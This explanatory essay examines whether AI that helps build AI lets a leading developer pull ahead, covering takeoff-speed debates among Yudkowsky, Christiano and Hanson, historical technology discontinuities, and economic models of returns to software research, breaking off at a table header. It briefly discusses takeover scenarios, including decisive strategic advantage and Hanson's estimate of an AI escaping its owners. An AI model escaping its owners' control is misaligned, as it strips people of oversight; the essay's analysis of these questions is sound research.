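# Leaders and followers when AI builds AI: will a lead grow, hold or change hands?

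## What does it mean to lead in AI, and how could a developer's own AI change the lead?

A few companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and compete to have the best one. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of the work. Today these companies give a growing share of it to their existing AI, which writes code, runs experiments and helps train its successor. Each system is therefore both a product and a tool for building the next one, which could affect whether the leading company pulls further ahead, keeps its distance or loses its place.

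The leader in AI is the company or country with the most capable AI at a given time, and any rival behind it is a follower. Suppose one developer finishes training a model in January, another finishes an equally good one in April, and each immediately uses its model to work on a successor. The follower's second model might again come three months after the leader's. The gap might grow if the leader keeps having better AI to help with its research. Or it might shrink, because by April the follower can study, buy or steal what the leader made in January.

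### Three things people call a lead

The time lead is the number of months the follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. Nobody knows it for certain until the follower gets there, so in practice people look back at how old the leader's models were when the follower matched them. Dario Amodei, who runs the American developer Anthropic, did this in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, judging that the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to matching American models seven to ten months older.

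The capability gap is how much more capable the leader's AI is than the follower's on the same day, expressed as a ratio or in points on an index. Capability has no natural unit, so the size of the gap depends on how capability is measured. A common measure is the length of the tasks a model can finish on its own, based on how long they would take a skilled person. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), that length used to double about every seven months and now doubles roughly every four.

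The gap can grow while the time lead stays the same. If the follower takes exactly the leader's path, three months late, the gap on any given day is whatever the leader gained in the last three months. With a doubling every seven months, the leader's tasks are about 35% longer than the follower's. With a doubling every four months, they are about 68% longer. If the doubling time fell to one month, the leader's tasks would be eight times as long, and the follower would still be three months behind. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, compares this to two identical cars that speed up one after the other on the ramp to a motorway. The distance between them grows, but the first car stays the same number of seconds ahead.

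People also use "lead" for an advantage in power or money, which does not follow in any fixed way from the other two kinds of lead. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to expect a large advantage and reasons to expect a small one. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. But even AI far beyond human ability might not speed up technology by much, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and compliance with regulation all take time.

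Two terms describe the extreme end of this scale. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage (the DSA of Kokotajlo's title) as a technological and other superiority sufficient to enable its holder "to achieve complete world domination". A party could have this advantage but be too cautious or too scrupulous to use it. RAND, an American research organisation, uses the term decisive economic advantage for an economic lead that reinforces itself until the rival can no longer restore the balance.

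### How AI helps to build AI

In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, describes much of the work at a large AI developer as finding optimisations in complicated software, designing and testing experiments for training, and building the interfaces people use to interact with the models. A great deal of this is software engineering, which current AI does well.

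The loop starts when a developer's AI writes code for the developer. Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

The next step is running experiments. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same test. The model receives a program that trains a small AI model and has to produce the fastest version that still passes the correctness checks. Claude rewrites the program, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

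Improvements of this kind, along with better data and training methods, then go into the next model. If that model is better at programming and running experiments than the last, the developer starts the next round of research with more capable AI.

The main job left to people is deciding what is worth trying, and models are making some progress there too. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether Claude's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64%. Because Anthropic chose moments at which the human's choice had room for improvement, and used its own model as the judge, these results are better evidence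 of the trend between models than of how Claude compares with people.

An intermediate AI system does part of AI research well but cannot yet do all of it without people. Every system in use today is of this kind. In September 2026 an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, collected companies' descriptions of their own systems. Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, meaning that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level instruction, under human supervision. OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Elon Musk had said in March that at his company xAI each model is built by the one before it, though not yet automatically. These descriptions do not share a definition, and none of them measures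 research speed-up, which is how many times faster AI progress runs with AI assistance than without it.

The generation time is the time one turn of the loop takes, from an AI system to the successor it helped to build. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run alone can take three months or more, although developers can also keep improving a model after its main training. The lead between the two developers in the example is therefore about as long as one training run.

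### Who is in front

As of early October 2026, two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, lead in AI, and which of them is ahead depends on the test. Around the middle of the year, according to the essay *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, Anthropic's lead had been strongest in coding agents, which write and run software by themselves and do more than any other AI to speed up research. OpenAI stayed close behind, while Google did not, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then roughly matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Both companies have since released stronger models, including Claude Mythos 5 in June and GPT-6 Astra in September. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by four months.

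Any such ranking covers only what outsiders can see. Developers also use their own AI for their own work before releasing it, or without releasing it at all, which is called internal deployment. Anthropic's charts list Mythos Preview twice, once when Anthropic's staff got access and once when it was later released. In the months between, the public ranking was out of date.

### From a loop to an explosion

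In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that such a loop could run away. He reasoned that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design an even better one. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human ability far behind.

Chan and colleagues use the term more loosely, for a sharp acceleration in which AI doing AI research squeezes years of AI progress into months or less. They concentrate on software. A developer can put a better model to work on research almost at once, while better chips usually have to wait years for factories. They also list factors that work against acceleration: new ideas get harder to find, computing power and data are limited, some tasks resist automation, and some steps take a long time. Economists use one number, the returns to software research, or r, to describe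 the balance between better AI researchers and harder problems. Once AI does all the research, each gain in AI software makes the next one come faster if r is above 1, and slower if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the gains from automation had not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion, but were probably getting close.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human research ability to far beyond it, and the shorter that period, the faster the takeoff. The textbook chapter *Takeoff*, from the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, distinguishes takeoff speed, which concerns what happens after powerful AI arrives, from timelines, which concern when it arrives. A takeoff can be fast even if it is smooth. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares this to Mount Everest, which has no sudden steps but is so steep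 that nobody would want to ski down it. He was describing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who measures takeoff from an earlier point and expects about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. AI well beyond human level would follow within another year. It may also be impossible to say exactly when takeoff started. Ball thinks the automation of AI research is unlikely to happen as one recognisable event, and that in an important sense it is already under way.

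### Four answers

The most dramatic view of the race is that whoever first crosses some threshold of ability suddenly wins. Its best-known proponents, Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky (one of the founders of AI safety as a field), pictured a single project whose AI goes through an intelligence explosion on its own and gains a decisive strategic advantage. Yudkowsky argues from evolution that a small change in a mind's design can enormously increase what it can do. A chimpanzee's brain shares most of its design with a human's, yet a chimpanzee has far less than a tenth of a human's effect on the world. If AI has such a step ahead of it, a lead of weeks might be enough to win.

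Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and the economist Robin Hanson expect gradual progress that keeps rivals close. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will have slightly worse AI first, and it will already transform the world. Alexander explains the testable form of this view in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. World output now doubles about every 25 years, and Christiano expects it to double within four years before it ever doubles within one. In such a world, the leader's rivals have AI nearly as good as its own, they trade and copy, and they can combine against it. Christiano does find it plausible that a major country could pull ahead of the others, but not that a single company could.

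So far, events fit Christiano's view better, at least in that several companies are using intermediate AI systems at the same time and none has pulled far ahead. This is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because the threshold he describes is beyond any current system.

Gradual progress might still let a lead grow. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) granted Christiano's premise but put the chance that one project could still gain such an advantage at 30% or more. In his model, every project uses public ideas and its own secret ones. The leader has more secret ideas than the others, so it works fastest and adds to its secrets fastest. He withdrew the argument in a later review because he had measured the lead in ideas and then treated it as a lead in time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, the leader needs ten times as many secret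 ideas to stay the same number of months ahead. He did not entirely give up the conclusion, but he no longer thought the argument supported it.

Amodei holds a related view about countries. He wrote that if China cannot get millions of advanced chips, the United States and its allies might for a while be the only countries with very powerful AI. Because AI can help make smarter AI, he added, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He presented this only as a possibility, and it depends as much on China lacking the chips as on AI helping to improve AI.

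The researcher Parker Whitfill doubts that the loop protects anyone's lead. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he imagines that OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and take the lead. It would have spent far less, because it never paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. This is an extreme case of a spillover, which is any flow of knowledge from leader to follower, whether by publication, hiring, imitation or theft. A milder case is distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. One commenter on Whitfill's post pointed out that OpenAI already accuses DeepSeek of distillation.

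Most of the replies were about what the leader chooses to sell. It could keep its best model for its own research and release something weaker or narrower. It could also limit how much outsiders use the model, which would hurt a follower badly if automated research needs a lot of computing power. But someone might steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, and one respondent thought this was likely. Whitfill himself asked what legal or technical means OpenAI could use to stop GPT-8 from helping a competitor that is a paying customer.

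## Will AI capability rise smoothly or in sudden jumps?

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about "foom", their name for a single AI improving itself so fast that it leaves the rest of the world behind. According to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they debated it again live in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The dispute matters for the race because a sudden jump would happen at one developer first, and its rivals would have nothing of comparable strength.

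### The case for a jump

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky expected progress either to peter out or to run away once AI takes over research. He compared research to investing. An investor who holds a bond and spends the interest has collected y = mt after t years, where m is the rate of return. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, the total is y = e^(mt), which grows faster the larger it gets. Human researchers have produced roughly exponential progress with brains that stay the same. If AI does the research, each improvement also makes the researcher better, so Yudkowsky thought it would be odd if the curve kept its old shape. Any outcome between petering out and running away would require diminishing returns to cancel this feedback almost exactly, which he compared to flying through a keyhole.

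One commenter objected that m can take any value, and that money compounding at 2% a year follows the same equation though nobody would call it an explosion. Another asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a six-month takeoff when he admitted he could not predict the path. He replied that people can estimate how small a target is without knowing where an asteroid will go. That answer works only if the possible speeds extend far beyond the ones people would experience as gradual, and he mostly assumed this instead of showing it.

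In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor as an analogy for this question. The reactor's behavior depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team pulled a control rod out of the pile six inches at a time, and after each pull the neutron level rose and then flattened out. Then Fermi ordered another twelve inches, which raised k above 1. Extrapolating from the earlier pulls would have predicted another plateau, but the neutron level kept climbing until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

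The same arithmetic works for AI if each improvement leads to k further improvements of the same size. One improvement then produces a total of 1/(1 − k) improvements, counting itself, which is 10 if k is 0.9 and 1,000 if k is 0.999. If k is 1.001, the total grows without limit. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange about Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky compared 0.999 with 1.001 to show that a slightly better AI could behave very differently from the one before it.

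Growth can still be slow after k passes 1 if each generation takes long enough. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its reaction rate doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach that k, the rate would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, the equivalent delay is the time each round of research takes. If each round brings 10% more improvement than the last and takes three months, the pace of improvement doubles in about 22 months. If a round takes a day, it doubles in about a week. This is why Yudkowsky's explosive scenario has the AI rewrite its own software, or buy or steal computing power, rather than wait for new chip factories. Today's long training runs count against the fastest versions of this scenario, though developers can change the software around a model much more quickly.

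Bostrom gave the idea its best-known formula in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

In Bostrom's model, the rate at which an AI improves is optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While people do the work, the effort hardly depends on how good the AI is. Past a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the AI supplies most of the effort itself, so optimization power grows with its ability. If recalcitrance stays constant, ability then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls, ability grows even faster, and if recalcitrance rises in proportion to ability, ability grows linearly. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might drop abruptly if a single missing insight had been holding back an otherwise complete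 system.

He also thought the number of contenders would depend on the takeoff's speed. If it lasted minutes, hours or days, he expected only one project to go through it, because two would have to start almost together to overlap. He thought several could take part in a takeoff lasting decades, and that one lasting months or years could involve either one project or several.

The most important threshold is AI that can do the whole research loop without people. Suppose AI does 90% of the work 100 times as fast as people, and people do the other 10% at their old speed. Research then runs only about nine times as fast, because the other steps have to wait for people. Once AI does the last 10% at that speed too, research runs 100 times as fast. A leader that gets there three months before its rival could use those months to make as much progress as people alone would make in 25 years, while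 the rival would make a little over two years' worth.

Christiano doubts that the last step would matter so much. He expects that people will be improving the output only modestly by the time they leave the process completely. A developer whose researchers had become the bottleneck could let the AI make more of the decisions and accept slightly worse results. The speed-up would then arrive over a longer period, and the rival would get most of it too.

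### The case for gradual growth

In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Hanson objects that the main reason to expect one team to jump far ahead would be that AI progress comes in unusually few, large lumps. Research on innovation in general finds that most of the value comes from many small innovations. If a model owes its ability to a hundred equal improvements, a rival missing five of them still has most of that ability, whereas a rival missing a single idea that provides half the ability is far behind.

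In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says he expects minds to be like other complicated things, such as living organisms and the industrial world, which advance through many small improvements. He also disputes the human brain as an example of a sudden jump. On his reading of the research, language and culture came from several modest changes to the brain, without a clear difference in its architecture.

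If useful ideas are small and scattered across many firms, each firm gains more from everyone else's work than from its own. Yudkowsky called this scenario an intelligence "combustion" and attributed it roughly to Hanson. In this scenario, the world economy as a whole improves AI, no single system contributes more than a tiny fraction, and growth speeds up gradually. Growth could still become very fast, since Hanson has predicted a world economy that doubles in somewhere between a month and a year.

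Hanson later put the chance of a scenario in which one AI grows explosively and escapes its owners at well under 1%. In the passage quoted in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he reasons that it is rare for an advance to be very lumpy, for a technique to improve abilities across the board, or for a powerful technique to stay secret inside one project for long. A technique with all three properties should be much rarer. That holds if the properties are unrelated, but a developer that found a large and general improvement would have an unusually strong reason to keep it secret.

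Christiano's argument is more about incentives than innovation. He expects a slightly worse AI to add nearly as much to growth and military power as a better one, so investors have a reason to build it early. If a given sum would pay for an AI that could take over the world, half that sum six months earlier would probably have paid for one that could transform the world and earn enormous profits for those six months. He also expects surprises mainly in neglected fields. Progress in a board game can jump when a large company takes over from a few hobbyists, but a jump is much harder once an entire industry is spending all it can.

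Christiano's test for a smooth rise is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Kokotajlo applied this test to the past, using longer periods for slower economies, and found a possible exception around the beginning of agriculture in about 9000 BC, for which records are sparse. World output has not yet doubled in four years or less, so the test has no result for AI yet.

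If Christiano is right and the second-best AI is nearly as useful as the best, its owner can use it to speed up research and to earn money for building the next one. It would also have military value. Christiano points out that a rival could have spent less, earlier, on a somewhat weaker system and used it to seize the leader's assets before the leader finished. It would therefore be hard for one project to go from ordinary to overwhelming strength while its rivals made no progress.

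### Could the weaker systems be too weak, or go unused?

Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems will come first, but he denies that 95% of the technology gives anything like 95% of the effect. In the 2021 exchange he points out that Chicago had an almost critical nuclear pile an hour before it had a critical one, and that the almost critical pile was of little use. He also notes that no earlier company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas now has a tenth of Amazon's market value, and that no cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas launched a year before it and had a tenth of its transactions.

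Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. AI developers are trying to make AI useful, so they should find the useful abilities as early as they can. Yudkowsky replies that evolution is still evidence of what is possible, because a small number of genetic changes added competence in a huge range of subjects at once. Neither argument settles much about today's AI, which developers train for usefulness but build very differently from a brain.

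The weaker systems could also work well but change little because people do not use them. Yudkowsky gives the example of vaccines, which scientists can already design in a day. Designing one in an hour would hardly help, because most of the delay is in approval and production. AI that could build houses would face the same planning rules as human builders. He therefore expects the economy to stay on trend until an AI is strong enough to get around such obstacles. A developer might also hide a system that was impressive but not decisive, to avoid attracting attention before the next one was ready.

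Christiano conceded part of this. He thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people refuse or are unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day start. A long ban on automated research, later repealed, could have this effect, and the first developer to restart would immediately get a large speed-up.

In 2026, by contrast, developers already use intermediate AI systems for much of their own work, whatever happens in the housing market. In 2021 Christiano predicted poor coding assistants, then slightly less poor ones, and so on until they sped up programming considerably. Yudkowsky replied that Codex, OpenAI's coding model of that year, had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level. Coding is now the clearest example of AI helping to build AI, and coding systems reached this point over years and many releases, as Christiano expected. Christiano's broader claim about the economy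 has less support so far. Ordinary economic growth isn't evidence against Yudkowsky's view either, since he expects it to continue until very late.

### Jumps in older technologies

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020), researchers asked for suggestions, collected data on 38 trends in about 21 areas, and compared each new record with what the past trend predicted. They measured each jump in years of progress at the usual rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and normally rises by two a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is worth 95 years.

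A jump equal to 10 to 100 years of progress counted as moderate, and anything above that as large. Twenty of the 38 trends had a moderate or large jump, and 15 had a large one. Many of these jumps came from patchy data, so the researchers also judged whether each stood out clearly from the trend before it. Twelve trends had a jump that was both large and clear, and ten events caused all of these jumps. Nuclear weapons were the most extreme modern case, adding about 7,000 years of progress in explosive energy per unit of weight. The researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so these shares are closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate.

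Whether an advance looks like a jump also depends on the trend it is compared with. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the accelerating curve that British warship sizes had been following. An AI model could likewise look like a sudden leap to someone who had extrapolated a straight line and missed the acceleration.

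Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains how steady improvement can cause a jump. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909, but it could fly only a few hundred feet, so it didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic. Aeroplanes gained speed and range year after year, and in 1919 one had enough range to cross without stopping. It was about four times as fast as the record-holding liner, so the record jumped to reflect years of gains in speed at once. Anyone following the trends in speed and range could have predicted the jump.

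This is probably the best historical model for a threshold in AI research. AI could get faster and cheaper at research tasks for years without replacing a research team, because it still makes too many mistakes to work alone for months. If it then became reliable enough, it would do the work of a very fast team from the start. But the jump in the record did not mean that the winners were far ahead, because several competitors were also preparing to fly the Atlantic in 1919.

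The study covered only two trends in AI: the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, and the accuracy of image recognition around 2012, when a network called AlexNet won the main competition. Neither had a jump of ten years or more. Ten years is a very coarse measure for a race in which leads last for months, which weakens the common use of this result as evidence for gradual progress. Grace mentions that one chess program was four years ahead of the trend and that AlexNet was a few years ahead of a very short one. A jump of that size by one AI developer today would put it further ahead than any developer is now.

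About 14% of the progress in the 38 trends came from large, clear jumps. Jumps were much more common in individual product features, such as the size of a ship, than in measures of how well a technology did its main job. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, a jump would be a reason to expect further fast progress, which would make it harder for a follower to wait for the leader to slow down.

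### From 2023 to 2026

The best broad measure of recent progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one scale. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and the record has since risen in small steps, reaching 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about eight points a year. Epoch's data from September 2026 still give about 14 points a year, and nothing in the index resembles Yudkowsky's runaway growth.

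Progress looks much more sudden on individual benchmarks. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether an AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. People can solve all of them. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI scored 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

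Slow improvement can produce results like this when a task has many steps that must all go right. If there are 50 steps, a model that gets each one right 90% of the time finishes the task in about 0.5% of attempts. At 95% it finishes in about 8%, and at 99% in about 61%. ARC-AGI-3 may not work this way, but scores on any test that requires a long run of correct decisions will tend to stay near zero and then rise quickly.

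Scores on different tests jump at different times, because some tests need fewer steps and others need different skills. AI's abilities are also uneven. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* (2026) describes a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which AI does very well on one task and fails on another that looks almost the same. The total score across enough such tests can rise steadily, even though hardly any of the individual scores do. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander similarly observes that British economic output forms a smooth curve through the Industrial Revolution.

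This is a reason not to rely on the index alone. If the ability to run a whole research project suddenly appeared, it might raise a few of the many scores and move the index by a few points. The steady trend since 2023 is therefore good evidence that general ability has not jumped, but weaker evidence about the ability to run research projects, which is the one Yudkowsky and Bostrom care about.

ARC-AGI-3 results do not support the idea of a lone winner either. Anthropic made the first big gain on the test, and OpenAI made the second within about six weeks. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, and on the same day it scored 99.9% when run with different software, which used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view. The remaining gap on the test therefore came largely from how people had set the model up. As Yudkowsky says, a small addition can evidently make a big difference, but a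 rival may be able to make a similar one.

### Smooth growth can still be fast

Christiano's test can classify smooth growth as a fast takeoff. A comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a case in which AI and human workers can replace each other completely, so total output is the sum of theirs. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. The four years before that also contain a doubling, so the takeoff just counts as slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, total output doubles in the year when AI goes from one eighth of human output to ten eighths. Over the previous four years, total output grew by only about a quarter, even allowing for normal human growth, so the takeoff counts as fast even though AI output grew at a steady rate.

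Davidson's model, which Open Philanthropy published, also has no built-in jumps. It ties AI progress to the computing power and software used in training. His central estimate is three years, with half a year on aggressive assumptions and about 16 years on conservative ones.

Smooth progress does not keep rivals close, either. Christiano suggested to Yudkowsky that AI might double the speed of the whole field's research, then double it again after six months, and again after another three. If the intervals kept halving, research speed would approach infinity twelve months after the first doubling. No real process could do that, but the earlier months illustrate how a gap can widen. If a follower is three months behind a leader on this path, the leader's research is 25% faster than the follower's at the leader's first doubling, twice as fast nine months later, and five times as fast early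 in the twelfth month. The gap in research speed grows even though the time lead stays at three months and neither developer has a sudden breakthrough.

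## How much can AI speed up the building of better AI?

Research can keep doubling in speed only if better AI speeds it up more than the shortage of easy ideas slows it down. Economists modeled both effects long before AI could write code, and many recent calculations about an intelligence explosion start from their model.

### The standard model

The economist Charles Jones proposed the model in 1995 for technology in general. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives its central equation as:

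rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of the technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is how productive each of them is. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work side by side. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they duplicate so much of each other's work that doubling their number makes progress only 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers improve a technology at half the percentage rate once it is four times as good.

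If the number of researchers is fixed and β is positive, technology's percentage growth therefore slows. In Jones's account, technology has kept growing exponentially because it allowed the population to grow, which supplied more researchers.

AI provides another supply. Suppose AI can do everything a human AI researcher does, and let A be the efficiency of the AI's software, meaning how much research a given amount of computing power produces. The number of researchers is then C × A, where C is the computing power that the developer gives to research. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the developer can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

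rate of improvement = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays fixed, the exponent 1 + λ − β, which Ord calls r, determines the shape of the curve. Each time A doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ, and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2^β. At r = 1 the two effects cancel and A grows exponentially. Below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, while above 1 each takes less time and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. He takes such a date to mean that the model must stop fitting reality before then, possibly after AI has improved enormously.

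Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the tipping point with an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency. After two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish them in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps rising by half while the number of AIs doubles, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. But if the number of papers triples each time, to six and then 18, the doublings take two months, then three, then four and a half. At the tipping point, the number of papers doubles each time, so every doubling takes two months.

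Forethought defines r as the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles, which is slightly different from Ord's definition. In Jones's symbols, Forethought's r is λ ÷ β. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, Ord's r is 1.5 and Forethought's is 2. Both are above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates, but the same value of r can imply different speeds under the two definitions. Published estimates mostly use Forethought's.

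### How large is r?

Researchers can estimate r from decades of human work on improving software, without waiting for AIs to do the research. The usual method compares how fast a kind of software improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. For image recognition, the field closest to today's AI among those it covers, Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing AI needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

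These figures leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and they mostly leave out new abilities, as opposed to doing the same things with less computing power. Correcting for either omission could double the estimate, so Forethought raises it to a range of about 1 to 4. But some of the discoveries behind these figures depended on the rapid growth in computing power over the same period. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains in large training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. Researchers would lose this source of new ideas if the stock of chips stopped growing, so Forethought lowers its range to between 0.5 and 2.

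That range includes the tipping point. Forethought still considers a software-driven explosion "at least decently likely" once AI does all the research, but the adjustments that most affect its estimate are judgements, and the data alone would support either outcome.

Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, rely on a later analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Its central estimates of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals for two of them extend below 1. Using the averages, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, roughly the present pace, progress would become ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

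This calculation uses an oddly high λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. In Ord's version of the model, λ can't exceed 1 because extra researchers get in each other's way. If λ is 1 and β is lowered to keep the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. That is still very fast, so the result depends much more on whether r stays above 1 than on this choice of λ.

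The calculation also starts from today's pace and ignores the jump in the workforce when AI takes over the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of a word). In one set of research tests, a model produced about 500,000 tokens on a task lasting up to a working day. At that rate, the chips would be equivalent to 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands of people the leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues say the true figure could be ten times higher or lower.

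The speedup depends heavily on λ, which reflects how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, a thousand times as many researchers work a thousand times as fast, but if λ is 0.3, they work only about eight times as fast. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the model with workforces this large, and that a vast number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. The first AI able to do the whole job might also need a lot of computing power for each task. In Forethought's example, if it has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of a few thousand people. Software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and Forethought guesses that full automation might cut this to a month or two, a modest speedup compared with the size of the workforce.

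Even with r below 1, software could improve dramatically within a year. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With Forethought's r at 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in ten months before progress slows to a more familiar pace. With r at 3, the next four take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

All of these figures assume that AI already does every research task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) drops that assumption and models two separate effects of better technology: more AI research from each chip, and a smaller share of tasks that only people can do. Those remaining tasks slow the rest of the research, so a developer needs AI that can take over new tasks as well as do its existing ones more efficiently.

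### Progress comes in generations

Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every discovery took effect immediately. In practice, AI improves in steps, because developers have to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next. Ord rebuilt the model around these steps and found that the time each generation takes matters more than the size of the gains.

He proves that ability can rise to infinity by a fixed date only if two conditions hold. The generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period, and the gains from all those generations must add up without limit. If the generation time stays the same, or never falls below some minimum, there is no such date, however large the gains are. Growth can still be faster than exponential if each generation brings a larger percentage gain than the last.

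A tiny difference in pace can determine whether a growth curve has a vertical asymptote, a date at which it goes straight up. If the first generation takes a year, the second takes half a year, the third takes a third of a year, and so on, the total time eventually exceeds any number of years, so there is no asymptote. If generation n instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly less, the total is finite and there is an asymptote. But that total is about 100 years, while the first path gets through more than 80 generations in its first five years. Whether a curve has an asymptote is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it would be in practice.

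The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out a more dramatic case in 1985. He imagined AI taking over the research that makes computers faster, at a time when computer speed was doubling every two years. Each doubling would make the AI researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling would take half as long. The doublings would take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, a total of four years.

If no doubling can take less than three months, about the length of a large training run today, the first four doublings take the same time as before because none of them was shorter than that. Afterwards, speed doubles every three months, which is ordinary exponential growth, although steep.

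| Time since the start | Research speed, no minimum | Research speed, three-month minimum |
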